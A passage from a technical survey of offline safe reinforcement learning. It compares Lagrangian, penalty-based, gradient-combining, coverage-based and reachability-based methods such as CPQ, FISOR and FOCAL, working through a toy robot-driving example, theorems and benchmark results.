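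PROCO reduced FISOR's average cost on the 17 tasks from 10.70 to 0.60, and FISOR met the limit on 15 of them. The average cost was 1.51 without the request for a stricter boundary and 1.27 without the simulated steps. The latter result shows that relabelling the log provided much of the benefit, but not enough to meet the limit on average. PROCO still depends on some knowledge of danger, which comes from the written rule and the 100 unsafe samples for each task.

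On the nine tasks that Zheng and colleagues also used, FISOR with PROCO averaged a reward of 0.15 and a cost of 0.36. FISOR trained on the whole logs had twice the reward, 0.30, with almost the same cost, 0.35.

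## Methods that put a price on cost

If the unsafe trajectories stay in the log, the training objective has to keep the policy from repeating their violations. The most common approach multiplies cost by a weight and subtracts the result from reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this weight, the Lagrange multiplier, as a learned price of violating the constraint.

### The Lagrangian recipe

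BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, which Xu and colleagues built as baselines, add such a price to ordinary offline methods. In each round of training, the reward critic and the cost critic take a Bellman update on a batch of logged transitions. The policy then moves towards actions with a higher $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$, while a closeness term holds it near the log. Finally, the multiplier changes in proportion to the estimated violation:

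$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C(\pi) - \kappa)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size, and $\hat C(\pi)$ is the cost critic's average estimate for the policy's actions in logged states. BCQ-Lag stays near the log by adjusting proposals from a generative model, so $\lambda$ is its only multiplier. BEAR-Lag has a second multiplier, $\alpha$, which weights closeness to the log and rises when the policy is too far from it.

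### Why the multipliers oscillate

At the junction in the two-leg example, the shortcut gives 4 more reward than the careful road and 1 more cost. With accurate critics and no closeness term, a policy that maximises $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$ always takes the shortcut when the multiplier $\lambda$ is below 4 and never takes it when $\lambda$ is above 4. If the cost limit is 0.1 and the step size is 1, $\lambda$ rises by 0.9 in a round with shortcuts and falls by 0.1 in a round without them, so it cycles around 4 and the robot takes the shortcut in about one round out of ten. The average cost over all rounds meets the limit, but the policy from any single round has a cost of either 0 or 1.

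The multiplier has a similar jump. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a fixed policy, the best multiplier switches from zero to its maximum as cost crosses the limit, even if the cost estimate is exact. Updating the multiplier in small steps smooths out this jump but adds a delay. The cost critic also needs many updates to reflect a changed policy, so the multiplier can keep rising after the policy has become safe, and then fall for too long.

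A KL penalty with a fixed weight reduces the oscillation, because it makes the share of shortcuts change gradually with $\lambda$. A closeness bound with its own multiplier $\alpha$ can increase the oscillation. When $\lambda$ rises, the policy takes fewer shortcuts and moves away from the log. This raises $\alpha$, which pulls the policy back towards the log's shortcuts, so $\lambda$ has to rise again.

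At the junction, no policy can meet both a cost limit of 0.1 and a KL bound of 0.2. If both multipliers have the same small step size, they keep rising forever, and the robot ends up taking the shortcut on about 17% of trips, which breaks both constraints. With larger steps or slow critics, the multipliers can rise alternately, as they did in BEAR-Lag. Xu and colleagues attribute BCQ-Lag's fluctuating scores to a similar cause.

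Liu and colleagues use a PID controller to update the multipliers in their versions of both methods. The update rule above is just the integral (I) part of such a controller, which responds to violations accumulated so far. The proportional (P) part responds to the current violation and the derivative (D) part to its trend, so adding them lets the multiplier react sooner. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that instability is widely recognised as a problem even with a single multiplier, and describes another remedy, a quadratic penalty on violations.

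### A stable multiplier can hide an unsafe policy

These remedies all rely on the estimated violation, which an offline learner cannot check against new trials. In the off-road example, the cost critic estimates a cost of 0 for a route whose true cost is 1. With $\alpha = 1$ and a limit of 0.1, the multiplier settles at about 5.0, where the estimated cost equals the limit. The robot then drives off-road on 62% of trips and takes the shortcut on another 10%. Its true cost is 0.72, but the training curves would show no sign of a problem.

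More generally, if the critic underestimates the final policy's cost by $b$, a controller that brings the estimate to $\kappa$ leaves the true cost at $\kappa + b$. Better control of the multiplier cannot remove this error.

### How CPQ works

Xu and colleagues designed CPQ (Constraints Penalized Q-learning) to avoid the conflict between being safe and staying close to the logged behaviour. CPQ treats actions outside the log as unsafe and gives the policy no credit for any unsafe action.

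CPQ first trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks, on the logged actions. The encoder turns a state and an action into a distribution over a short code $z$, and the decoder reconstructs the action from the state and the code. Training also pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution. CPQ then samples several actions from the current policy and flags an action as out-of-distribution if

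$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid s,a)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,1)\big) \ge d,$$

where $q$ is the encoder's output and $d$ is a threshold that the developer sets. For a one-dimensional code with mean $m$ and a standard deviation of 1, this divergence is $m^2/2$. A code centred at 0.5 scores 0.125, and one centred at 3 scores 4.5.

CPQ then raises the estimated cost of the flagged actions. The cost critic minimises

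$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_c - \mathcal T^\pi Q_c)^2\big] \;-\; \xi\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big],$$

where $\mathcal T^\pi Q_c$ is the usual Bellman target, $\nu$ is the distribution of flagged actions, and $\xi$ is a weight. The first term keeps estimates for logged actions close to their targets, and the second pushes up the estimates for flagged actions. CPQ increases $\xi$ until the flagged actions have an average estimated cost of 1.5 times the limit.

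The reward critic then learns only from actions that pass the cost test. Its target is

$$r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbb 1\big(Q_c(s',a')\le\kappa\big)\,Q_r(s',a')\big],$$

so an action with an estimated cost above the limit contributes a value of 0. Finally, the policy maximises $\mathbb 1(Q_c\le\kappa)\,Q_r$, which applies the same test. At the junction, with a limit of 0.1, the estimates are as follows.

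| Choice | Estimated reward | Original cost estimate | Cost estimate in CPQ | Value to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Off-road | 8 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

The robot always chooses careful driving over the shortcut, however many logged drivers took the shortcut. It drives fast on leg one and earns a total reward of 5 at zero cost. CPQ tests each action separately, so it cannot take the shortcut on one trip in ten, even though the limit would allow that.

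Xu and colleagues first tried the altered cost critic in the ordinary objective $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$, but it worked poorly. That objective depends on the size of each cost estimate, which CPQ distorts by design. CPQ's test depends only on whether the estimate is above the limit.

A value of 0 is a penalty only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. If the best safe action in a state had a value of −2, a rejected action with a value of 0 would rank above it.

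### CPQ's experiment and guarantee

The original experiment used logs that were half safe and half unsafe, from three robots in the MuJoCo simulator. The cost was motor torque, with a limit of 30, and the goal was to extend the life of the motors. Xu and colleagues trained each method for half a million steps and tested it on ten episodes every 5,000 steps.

CPQ earned more reward than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag while meeting the cost limit. CBPL, an earlier method designed for logs with broad coverage, diverged on all three robots. CPQ also worked when Xu and colleagues changed the limit, whereas a policy cloned from the safe half of the logs can only follow the limit its data came from. CPQ's cost sometimes stayed below the limit, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the autoencoder flagging some logged actions by mistake.

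This was a fairly easy test for a cost critic. Torque depends directly on the chosen action and has a value at every step, while the cost of a collision may come many steps after the decision that caused it.

Two theorems support the method. One treats the critics as tables and shows that raising the cost of flagged actions gives

$$\hat Q_c = Q_c + \frac{\xi}{2}\,(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\,\frac{\nu}{\pi_\beta},$$

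where $P^\pi$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next. If every flagged action is at least $1/\epsilon$ times as common under $\nu$ as in the log, a weight of $\xi = 2\epsilon\kappa$ is enough to lift its estimate to the limit. The inverse matrix adds up corrections from later steps, so it also raises the estimated cost of logged actions that lead to states where the policy still chooses flagged ones.

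The other theorem states that the policy's estimated cost ends up within the limit in every logged state. The proof assumes that the policy chooses only actions that pass the test, so every logged state needs at least one such action. Suppose the first leg has an unavoidable cost of 6, the shortcut adds another 6, and the limit is 10. At the junction, the shortcut passes because its remaining cost is 6, so CPQ takes it and the trip's total cost is 12, whereas a careful driver would have met the limit. At the start, every action fails the test and has a value of 0, so the values provide no basis for choosing differently.

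The theorem also bounds the gap between the learned reward and the best safe reward by

$$\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^3}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}}+\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{g}}\right)\sqrt{\delta}.$$

Here $\delta$ limits the squared error of each critic update, and $g$ is the lowest probability in the log of any state the policy reaches. At $\gamma = 0.99$, with rewards of up to 1 per step, the bound is uninformative unless $\delta$ is below about $6\times10^{-8}$. Neither theorem shows that a neural network reaches this accuracy or that the autoencoder flags the right actions.

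### Reckless on some tasks and inert on others

CPQ's early success did not carry over to the DSRL benchmark. On CarButton2, Liu and colleagues measured its cost at 12.51 times the limit, ten times the cost of a policy cloned from the whole log. On three MetaDrive tasks, CPQ had almost no cost but a normalised reward below zero. Liu and colleagues trace both failures to the cost critic, which can underestimate cost on some tasks and overestimate it on others.

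The cost test amplifies these errors. Under a limit of 10, an action with an estimated cost of 9.9 keeps its full value, while one with an estimate of 10.1 loses all of it. If the critic overestimates costs so much that every action fails the test, the policy has nothing to maximise. If it underestimates the cost of a dangerous action enough for it to pass, and the action has a high reward, the policy will choose it. CPQ has no closeness term to prevent this, and the autoencoder can't help if the action is common in the log.

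When Liu and colleagues also added outlier trajectories with unusually high reward and low cost to the logs, CPQ's reward fell and its cost rose sharply on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. These trajectories are especially misleading for a method that maximises reward among actions that appear safe.

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises cost estimates and lowers reward estimates for both unsafe and out-of-distribution actions, and brings back the Lagrange multiplier. It treats overestimating some costs as acceptable because the policy will then avoid those actions. This addresses recklessness, but it could make an inert policy even more cautious.

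### DRCORL: reconciling reward and cost gradients

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (Guo and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) replaces the multiplier with a rule for combining gradients. Its method, DRCORL, keeps a simple policy close to a diffusion model of the log.

The developer sets a margin on each side of the cost limit. When the estimated cost is below the lower margin, training follows the reward gradient $g_r$. Above the upper margin, it follows $g_c$, the direction that lowers cost. Between the margins, it averages the two gradients if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. Otherwise, it removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other before averaging them. The corrected reward gradient is $g_r - (u\cdot g_r)\,u$, where $u$ is $g_c$ scaled to length 1. Swapping the roles of $g_r$ and $g_c$ gives the corrected cost gradient.

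If $g_r = (3, 0)$ and $g_c = (-0.6, 0.8)$, their plain average, $(1.2, 0.4)$, raises both reward and cost, because the reward gradient is much larger. The corrected gradients are $(1.92, 1.44)$ and $(0, 0.8)$, and their average, $(0.96, 1.12)$, raises reward and lowers cost. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both corrected gradients are zero and the policy stops changing. At the junction, where taking more shortcuts always raises both reward and cost, training could therefore stop anywhere between the margins, including slightly above the limit.

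DRCORL still chooses its gradient based on the estimated cost, using its deliberately high estimate from several critics. Guo and colleagues also tried three schedules for the strength of the KL penalty. Gradually weakening the penalty, so that the policy starts close to the log and moves away later, gave the best reward. DRCORL met a cost limit of 10 on all four speed-limited walking and running tasks in their main table.

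Guo and colleagues' convergence theorem covers finite sets of states and actions and leaves out the KL penalty, although that penalty is central to the method. The theorem includes the error of evaluating policies from the log as a separate term, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the critics are. They list zero violations and robustness to poor data as open problems.

### O3SRL: choosing the multiplier by trial

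Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the multiplier but change how it is set. Their method, O3SRL, treats training as a game in which the policy maximises the penalised return and the multiplier minimises it. "Online" refers to the optimisation method, since the agent never interacts with the environment. For each multiplier, O3SRL relabels the log with the reward

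$$r' = r - \lambda\big(c - (1-\gamma)\kappa\big)$$

and runs an ordinary offline algorithm on it. The second term in the brackets spreads the cost limit over the steps, so a policy earns a small bonus for staying below it.

Adjusting $\lambda$ continuously would require estimating the policy's value from the log in every round, and the errors could build up. Chemingui and colleagues instead choose from a few fixed multipliers with EXP3, an algorithm for repeated choices in which only the result of the chosen option is known. If EXP3 chooses a multiplier with probability $p$ and the penalised return is $\tilde V$, it multiplies $p$ by $e^{-\eta \tilde V/p}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

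A multiplier that is too small leaves the policy with a high penalised return, so EXP3 chooses it less often.

At the junction, with a limit of 0.1 and only the multipliers 0 and 5, the best penalised returns are 5 and 1.5 respectively. EXP3 would come to favour the multiplier 5, and the robot would always drive carefully, which is safe but gives up the small amount of shortcut use that the limit allows. A finer set could include the multiplier 4, which gives an exact balance. The experiments fit this pattern. With two multipliers, cost was near zero on all six tasks tested. Five multipliers gave slightly more reward on several of them, and ten added little.

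Chemingui and colleagues prove that the average of all the policies and multipliers is close to a solution of the game. With $K$ multipliers and $T$ rounds, the error is of order

$$\epsilon_{\text{offline}} + \sqrt{K/T} + 1/K,$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{offline}}$ is the error of the offline algorithm. The version they tested takes two shortcuts that the proof does not cover. It makes only ten gradient updates per round instead of training to convergence, and it returns the last policy instead of the average. O3SRL also avoids a separate evaluation step, but not the need for a value estimate. If $\tilde V$ comes from a critic that underestimates cost, EXP3 will choose multipliers that are too small.

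With a cost limit of 5, O3SRL's mean cost was within the limit on all eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks and averaged 16% of the limit across them. But a mean within the limit can include runs that exceed it. On DroneRun, three training runs had a mean normalised cost of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs cannot be negative, these figures imply that two runs had almost no cost and the third had about twice the limit.

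### Safe-DQL: a fixed price above the limit

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Policies*, use a fixed price that applies only above the limit. In their method, Safe-DQL, the diffusion model is itself the policy. It minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{BC}} \;-\; w\,\mathbb{E}[Q_r] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, Q_c^{\max}-\kappa)\big],$$

where $L_{\mathrm{BC}}$ is the loss for imitating the log, $w$ is the weight on reward, and $Q_c^{\max}$ is the higher of two cost critics' estimates. With a fixed $\lambda$, nothing oscillates. The penalty applies to each action, as in CPQ, but grows gradually with the excess instead of removing all of the action's value. At the junction, with a limit of 0.1, it outweighs the shortcut's extra reward once $\lambda$ exceeds $4/0.9$, or about 4.4.

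On the 12 DSRL tasks that Kushwaha and colleagues report, Safe-DQL's average cost was at most 0.45 times the limit. They also prove that its true cost exceeds the limit by no more than

$$\varepsilon_c + \frac{L_{\mathrm{BC}}(\pi_0) + 2wB_r}{\lambda} + \Delta,$$

where $\varepsilon_c$ is the cost critic's error, $\pi_0$ is some safe policy, $B_r$ is the largest possible return, and $\Delta$ accounts for training on logged states instead of starting states. With $w = 1$, rewards of up to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $2wB_r$ is 200. A multiplier of 100 then allows an excess of 2, about as much as the whole training limit that corresponds to a benchmark limit of 20.

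The assumptions are demanding. The log must cover every policy in the class, and training must find the global minimum of a neural network's loss. The critic's error must also stay below $\varepsilon_c$ for every state and action, including those that never appear in the log. In the off-road example, the error is 1 and the limit is 0.1, so the guarantee does not rule out the dangerous route.

### Guarantees when the log covers only some policies

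A more useful guarantee would require the log to cover only one good policy. The usual measure of coverage compares how often a policy visits each state-action pair with how often the pair appears in the log:

$$M_\pi = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)}.$$

In the original two-leg log, driving fast and then carefully has $M_\pi = 2$, because half the drivers made each of those choices. If only one driver in a hundred had been careful, $M_\pi$ would be 100. Driving off-road has an infinite $M_\pi$. Full coverage requires a finite bound for every policy, while partial coverage requires one only for the policy the learner has to match. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that full coverage is unrealistic for safety problems, since someone would have to record every dangerous action in every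 dangerous state.

Lagrangian methods seem to need full coverage because the multiplier is adjusted using the estimated cost of every policy that arises during training. Some of those policies may take actions that are missing from the log, even if the final policy does not. Wei and colleagues conjecture that Lagrangian methods cannot avoid this requirement.

WSAC puts a large fixed penalty on any cost above that of a reference policy. Among value functions that roughly fit the log, it picks a reward critic that makes the policy look worse than the reference and a cost critic that makes it look more dangerous. The log has no data on driving off-road, so these critics can assign an off-road route a low reward and a high cost. The policy then gains nothing by choosing that route.

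Wei and colleagues prove that the learned policy earns nearly as much reward as the reference policy and incurs nearly as little cost, provided the log covers the reference policy. Apart from errors in optimisation and in fitting the value functions, the gaps shrink as $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ samples. The bound on cost has an additional term, $1/\big((1-\gamma)\lambda\big)$. A benchmark cost limit of 20 over 1,000 steps is 0.02 per step. To keep this term to no more than a tenth of that at $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda$ must be at least 50,000.

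The guarantee is relative to the reference policy, so the choice of reference matters when the dataset is mixed. With the half-unsafe log's behaviour policy as the reference, cost is only guaranteed to be at most about 0.5, which is well above the limit of 0.1. A policy cloned from the slow, careful trips would be a safe reference, but the guaranteed reward would then be only about 2. A developer would already need to have the best safe policy, and use it as the reference, to get a guarantee of matching it.

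Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) remove the need for a reference in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*. Their method, PDOCRL, learns a weight for each logged state-action pair, along with a policy and a multiplier. The training objective is a weighted average over the log, so it needs no separate cost estimate for each intermediate policy. They prove that the learned policy is nearly optimal and nearly within the cost limit if the log covers an optimal safe policy. Because PDOCRL uses a multiplier, Wei and colleagues' conjecture cannot hold for all methods that use one.

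The error bound grows in proportion to $M_\pi$ and shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ samples. If the share of careful drivers falls from a half to one in a hundred, $M_\pi$ rises from 2 to 100, and keeping the same error bound takes 2,500 times as much data. The theorem also requires a policy whose cost is below the limit by a positive margin. No such policy exists when the limit is zero and costs are never negative.

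Even with enough data, training can produce a suboptimal policy. Ko and colleagues construct a problem in which the available functions include the optimal policy and its values, but the training objective also has a stable solution with a suboptimal policy. To rule this out, they assume that the critic class contains the exact value functions of every policy in the policy class, combined with those for the constraints. They call this a strong condition and leave open whether a weaker one would suffice.

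### What remains unproved for neural networks

None of these theorems covers the neural networks that the papers test. Wei and colleagues assume a policy optimiser whose average regret shrinks towards zero, and critics that solve a difficult minimisation problem over a class of functions. Their practical version uses ordinary gradient steps instead. It met the limit on all four tasks in their main comparison, but the theorem does not explain this result. Ko and colleagues consider the theoretical algorithm intractable because of its critic functions, although Wei and colleagues describe it as efficient.

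PDOCRL avoids that problem, but its test results also fall short of its theoretical guarantee. It met the cost limit on all eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, but its normalised reward was 0.03 on AntRun, 0.00 on AntCircle and −0.26 on DroneCircle. A near-optimal policy would have scored much higher. The theorem's conditions must have failed on these tasks, or the logs were too small for its bound to be useful.

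The proofs for WSAC and PDOCRL also assume that the logged transitions are independent samples, although consecutive steps of a real trajectory are strongly related. Both theorems apply to a policy drawn at random from all training rounds. In the oscillating example at the junction, such a draw meets the limit of 0.1 on average, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the robot takes the shortcut on every trip.

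## Methods that first find where safety is still possible

A single multiplier trades cost against reward at the same rate in every state. A fixed rate suits neither a car on a clear road, which can avoid violations altogether, nor a car already sliding towards a wall, which can only limit the damage. Another group of methods first estimates which states are feasible, meaning that a policy can still avoid violations from there, then trains the policy towards one goal in those states and a different goal in the rest.

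### The worst future violation

These methods start from a function $h(s)$ that is positive when state $s$ violates the constraint and zero or negative when it does not. The hazard of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the largest value of $h$ on the trajectory that follows:

$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \max_t h(s_t), \qquad V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi V_h^\pi(s).$$

The hazard of an action, $Q_h(s,a)$, is the same quantity when the agent must start with action $a$. A state is feasible if $V_h^*(s) \le 0$, which means that some policy can avoid every future violation from there. Control engineers call this kind of calculation Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied it to agents that learn online.

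The DSRL logs record costs but not $h$, so Zheng and colleagues set $h$ to −1 in states without a cost and to 25 in all others. Keswani and colleagues use the same values. The gap between −1 and 0 makes the boundary easier to locate. An estimated cost is rarely exactly 0, even in a feasible state, but the true hazard there is −1, so the state is still classified correctly if the hazard estimate is off by less than 1.

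### A Bellman update for the worst case

A state's hazard is the worst violation from that state onward, which equals the larger of its current violation and the next state's hazard. Applying this rule repeatedly does not always give the correct hazard. Suppose a car circles a track where every state is safe, with a violation of −1, but the critic starts with a hazard of 5 for every state. Each update takes the larger of −1 and 5, so the estimate stays at 5 when it should be −1.

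*λ-Reachability* (2026) describes the standard remedy, a discounted update that Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019. In the form that both offline methods use, the training target for a logged action is

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\big(h(s),\, V_h(s')\big).$$

On the circular track with $\gamma = 0.99$, each round now shrinks the gap between the estimate and −1 by 1%. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this shrinking of errors guarantees convergence to a unique solution.

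Discounting can also make an infeasible state count as feasible. If a violation is unavoidable and can be delayed by at most $k$ steps, the discounted hazard is $26\gamma^k - 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is positive for up to 324 steps. Beyond that it falls below zero, and the state counts as feasible. With $h = 1$ for violations instead of 25, the limit would be only 68 steps. A car that can no longer brake usually crashes in far fewer steps than either limit, but a slow chemical process might not reach a violation that soon.

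The same formula shows a limit of the two-valued $h$. A later violation has a lower discounted hazard, so minimising hazard in an infeasible state postpones the first violation rather than reducing the number of violations. In a violating state, every action has a hazard of exactly 25, whether the agent leaves at once or stays for fifty steps, so even an accurate hazard critic cannot be used to find a way out.

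### Estimating the safest logged action

The update needs $V_h(s')$, the hazard of the safest action in the next state. To avoid searching over unlogged actions, Zheng and colleagues reverse the asymmetric loss of implicit Q-learning. With $u = Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s)$, they minimise

$$L_{\text{rev}}(u) = \big|\omega - \mathbb 1(u>0)\big|\,u^2, \qquad 0.5 < \omega < 1,$$

over logged actions only. At $\omega = 0.9$, an estimate above an action's hazard costs nine times as much as one equally far below it, so $V_h$ settles near the low end of the logged hazards. As $\omega$ approaches 1, it approaches the lowest.

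Both methods use $\omega = 0.9$, which can leave the estimate well above the minimum. The table, which omits discounting, shows a state where some logged actions lead directly to a violation (hazard 25) and the rest are safe (hazard −1). The correct value in every row is −1, because a safe action exists.

| Share of logged actions that lead to a violation | Estimate at ω = 0.9 | Estimate at ω = 0.99 |
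|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.68 | −0.97 |
| 25% | −0.07 | −0.91 |
| 50% | 1.60 | −0.74 |
| 90% | 12.00 | 1.17 |

At $\omega = 0.9$, a state looks infeasible once about 26% of the logged actions in it are dangerous. In the two-leg example, half the drivers at the junction took the shortcut and the other half drove on without a violation, yet the junction gets a hazard of 1.6. Both speeds lead to that junction, so the start of the route looks infeasible too.

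Zheng and colleagues found in a small navigation task that lower values of $\omega$ shrink the estimated feasible region. They consider this acceptable because the errors are on the cautious side. If $\omega$ is very close to 1, a single mislabelled or lucky action can make a dangerous state look safe.

### Why the log has to contain violations

The value 25 enters the calculation only through logged violations. Without them, every state looks feasible. This happened to FISOR, Zheng and colleagues' method, when Xue and colleagues removed the unsafe data. Unsafe trajectories supply the positive values, and the Bellman update carries them back to the last state where an agent could still have avoided the violation. Placing the boundary accurately also requires logged safe behaviour near it.

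Keswani and colleagues tested a milder shortage of violations by training their own method on only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost. They could not use zero-cost trajectories alone because these made up less than 3% of the logs. On three speed-limited tasks, the policy still had zero cost, but reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on AntVelocity and from 0.83 to 0.27 on Hopper, while hardly changing on HalfCheetah. The retained trajectories had average costs between 10 and 19, so the critic still had many violations to learn from. The cost in these tasks also depends directly on speed, which makes danger easier to recognise than when it comes from a collision many steps ahead.

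### Two goals and one log

With the boundary in place, the task splits into two problems:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{feasible states:}\quad & \max_\pi\; V_r^\pi(s) \quad \text{subject to } V_h^\pi(s)\le 0,\\
\text{infeasible states:}\quad & \min_\pi\; V_h^\pi(s),
\end{aligned}$$

where $V_r^\pi$ is expected future reward. Both problems also limit the KL divergence from the behaviour policy. Reward plays no part in infeasible states, where a violation is coming anyway.

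FISOR learns the hazard critic and the reward critic from the log before training the policy. Solving these problems directly would require training all three together, so errors in one would affect the others. FISOR then replaces the condition on the whole trajectory with a test on each action. In a feasible state, the policy may take only actions with $Q_h(s,a) \le 0$. Each such action leads to another feasible state, so a policy that starts in a feasible state and always passes the test never causes a violation.

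This argument holds only if the policy passes the test in every state it reaches. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that training can enforce the test only in logged states, and they give this as one reason FISOR still has some violations.

### Weighted cloning in FISOR

The KL limit gives an exact solution of the same exponential form as before, with a different weight in each region:

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\, w(s,a), \qquad
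w(s,a) = \begin{cases} e^{\alpha_1 A_r(s,a)}\;\mathbb 1\big(Q_h(s,a)\le 0\big) & \text{if } V_h(s)\le 0,\\[2pt] e^{-\alpha_2 A_h(s,a)} & \text{if } V_h(s)>0.\end{cases}$$

The advantages $A_r = Q_r - V_r$ and $A_h = Q_h - V_h$ measure how an action compares with the state's estimated value. FISOR learns this policy by weighted behaviour cloning, which imitates logged actions and gives better ones larger weights. It uses $\alpha_1 = 3$ and $\alpha_2 = 5$, and caps the weights at 100 in feasible states and 150 in infeasible ones. Hazards range from −1 to 25, but the cap in infeasible states gives the same weight to all actions whose hazard is more than about 1 below the state's value.

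In the two-leg example, with the junction's hazard at 1.6, the careful option gets the maximum weight of 150 and the shortcut gets almost zero, so the robot drives carefully despite the wrong classification. But on leg one, both speeds have the same hazard, and reward does not count because the state looks infeasible. The robot therefore copies the log and drives fast half the time, which gives an average return of 3.5 instead of 5. At $\omega = 0.99$, both states look feasible, and the robot would almost always drive fast.

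The policy is a diffusion model. Training adds random noise to a logged action, and a network learns to predict that noise. FISOR multiplies each example's prediction error by $w(s,a)$. Zheng and colleagues prove that a model with the lowest weighted error samples from exactly the policy above, so FISOR does not need a separate network to steer the sampling. It generates 16 candidate actions using five denoising steps and picks the safest.

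Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of reachability by replacing the hazard critic with an ordinary cost value when classifying states. Each cell gives normalised reward, then normalised cost, under a cost limit of 5.

| Task | FISOR | With a cost value instead |
|---|---|---|
| AntRun | 0.45 / 0.03 | 0.30 / 0.44 |
| BallRun | 0.18 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.14 |
| CarRun | 0.73 / 0.14 | −0.33 / 0.00 |
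| DroneRun | 0.30 / 0.55 | −0.11 / 5.12 |
| AntCircle | 0.20 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| BallCircle | 0.34 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.81 |
| CarCircle | 0.40 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 2.16 |
| DroneCircle | 0.48 / 0.00 | −0.21 / 0.26 |

Reward falls on every task, most of all on CarRun. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to small errors in the cost value, which make most states look infeasible, so the policy rarely pursues reward. Cost also rises on six tasks, which excessive caution alone would not explain. Such an inaccurate classifier probably also guides the policy badly in the states it labels infeasible.

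FISOR's diffusion model also matters. The full method met the cost limit on all six car tasks, but it exceeded the limit on five of them when a simple Gaussian policy replaced the diffusion model. Removing the examples from infeasible states had a similar effect, as reported earlier.

Reachability alone was not enough to keep cost within the limit. Zheng and colleagues adapted *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* to the offline setting by adding a TD3+BC penalty, and trained the hazard critic, the policy and a multiplier together. On the eight tasks in the table, this version averaged a reward of −0.08 and a cost of 17.13 times the limit. The two methods also use different kinds of policy, so separate training may not explain the whole gap between them.

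FISOR's reward critic still learns from every logged action, safe or not, so it can value a state highly because of rewards that only unsafe actions could reach. This does no harm in the two-leg example because both speeds lead to the same junction. But if driving fast led to a different junction with a higher-reward shortcut, FISOR might drive there for that reward even though its safety test would then rule out the shortcut.

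### Following the critics' gradients in FOCAL

A policy trained by weighted cloning can only choose actions close to those in the log. The weights rank logged actions but don't show in which direction to change an action to improve it. In November 2026, Keswani and colleagues proposed FOCAL (Feasibility-Optimized Conditional Actor Learning), which learns its critics much as FISOR does but trains the policy with the critics' gradients.

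The policy is a conditional variational autoencoder, with an encoder and a decoder like those CPQ uses to flag unusual actions. During training, the encoder compresses each logged action into a code $z$ of 32 numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the action as $\hat a$. To choose an action after training, FOCAL draws a code from a normal distribution and decodes it in one step, without the encoder.

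FOCAL assigns each logged transition to one critic, or to neither:

| Estimated hazard of the state | Estimated hazard of the logged action | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| $V_h \le 0$ | $Q_h \le 0$ | minimise $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 - \lambda_r Q_r(s,\hat a)$ |
| $V_h > 0$ | $Q_h > 0$ | minimise $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda_h Q_h(s,\hat a)$ |
| $V_h \le 0$ | $Q_h > 0$ | none |
| $V_h > 0$ | $Q_h \le 0$ | none |

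The reconstruction error $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2$ acts as the behaviour regulariser. As in CPQ, training also pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution, which here makes the codes sampled when the policy is used resemble those seen in training. FOCAL divides $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_h$ by the average size of the critic's output, so the same settings work across tasks with different reward scales. FOCAL needs no multiplier to balance reward against safety, because no example combines the two critics.

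Unsafe actions in feasible states can be discarded because a safe alternative exists. FISOR also gives them zero weight. The last row covers actions labelled safe in states labelled infeasible. A state with a safe action is feasible by definition, so Keswani and colleagues treat such a transition as a contradiction between two imperfect critics and discard it.

But the contradiction can also arise without any network error, because $V_h$ is not the true minimum. At the two-leg junction, the state's hazard is 1.6 and the careful option's is −1. FOCAL would discard every careful trip and keep the shortcuts, leaving only the hazard gradient to move the policy away from them. FISOR gives those careful trips its maximum weight. Keswani and colleagues report this check only for AntVelocity, where fewer than 5% of transitions were contradictory and keeping them made little difference. A log with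 many dangerous actions close to safe ones could give a different result.

The reward term can also push an action towards danger. Suppose the reward and hazard critics change by at most $L_r$ and $L_h$ per unit change in the action. Keswani and colleagues prove that the training target in a feasible state has an estimated hazard of at most $\lambda_r L_r L_h/2$. This bound is above zero, so the target may lie slightly past the safety boundary. FOCAL relies on a later check of candidate actions to catch such cases.

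### How critic errors reach the policy

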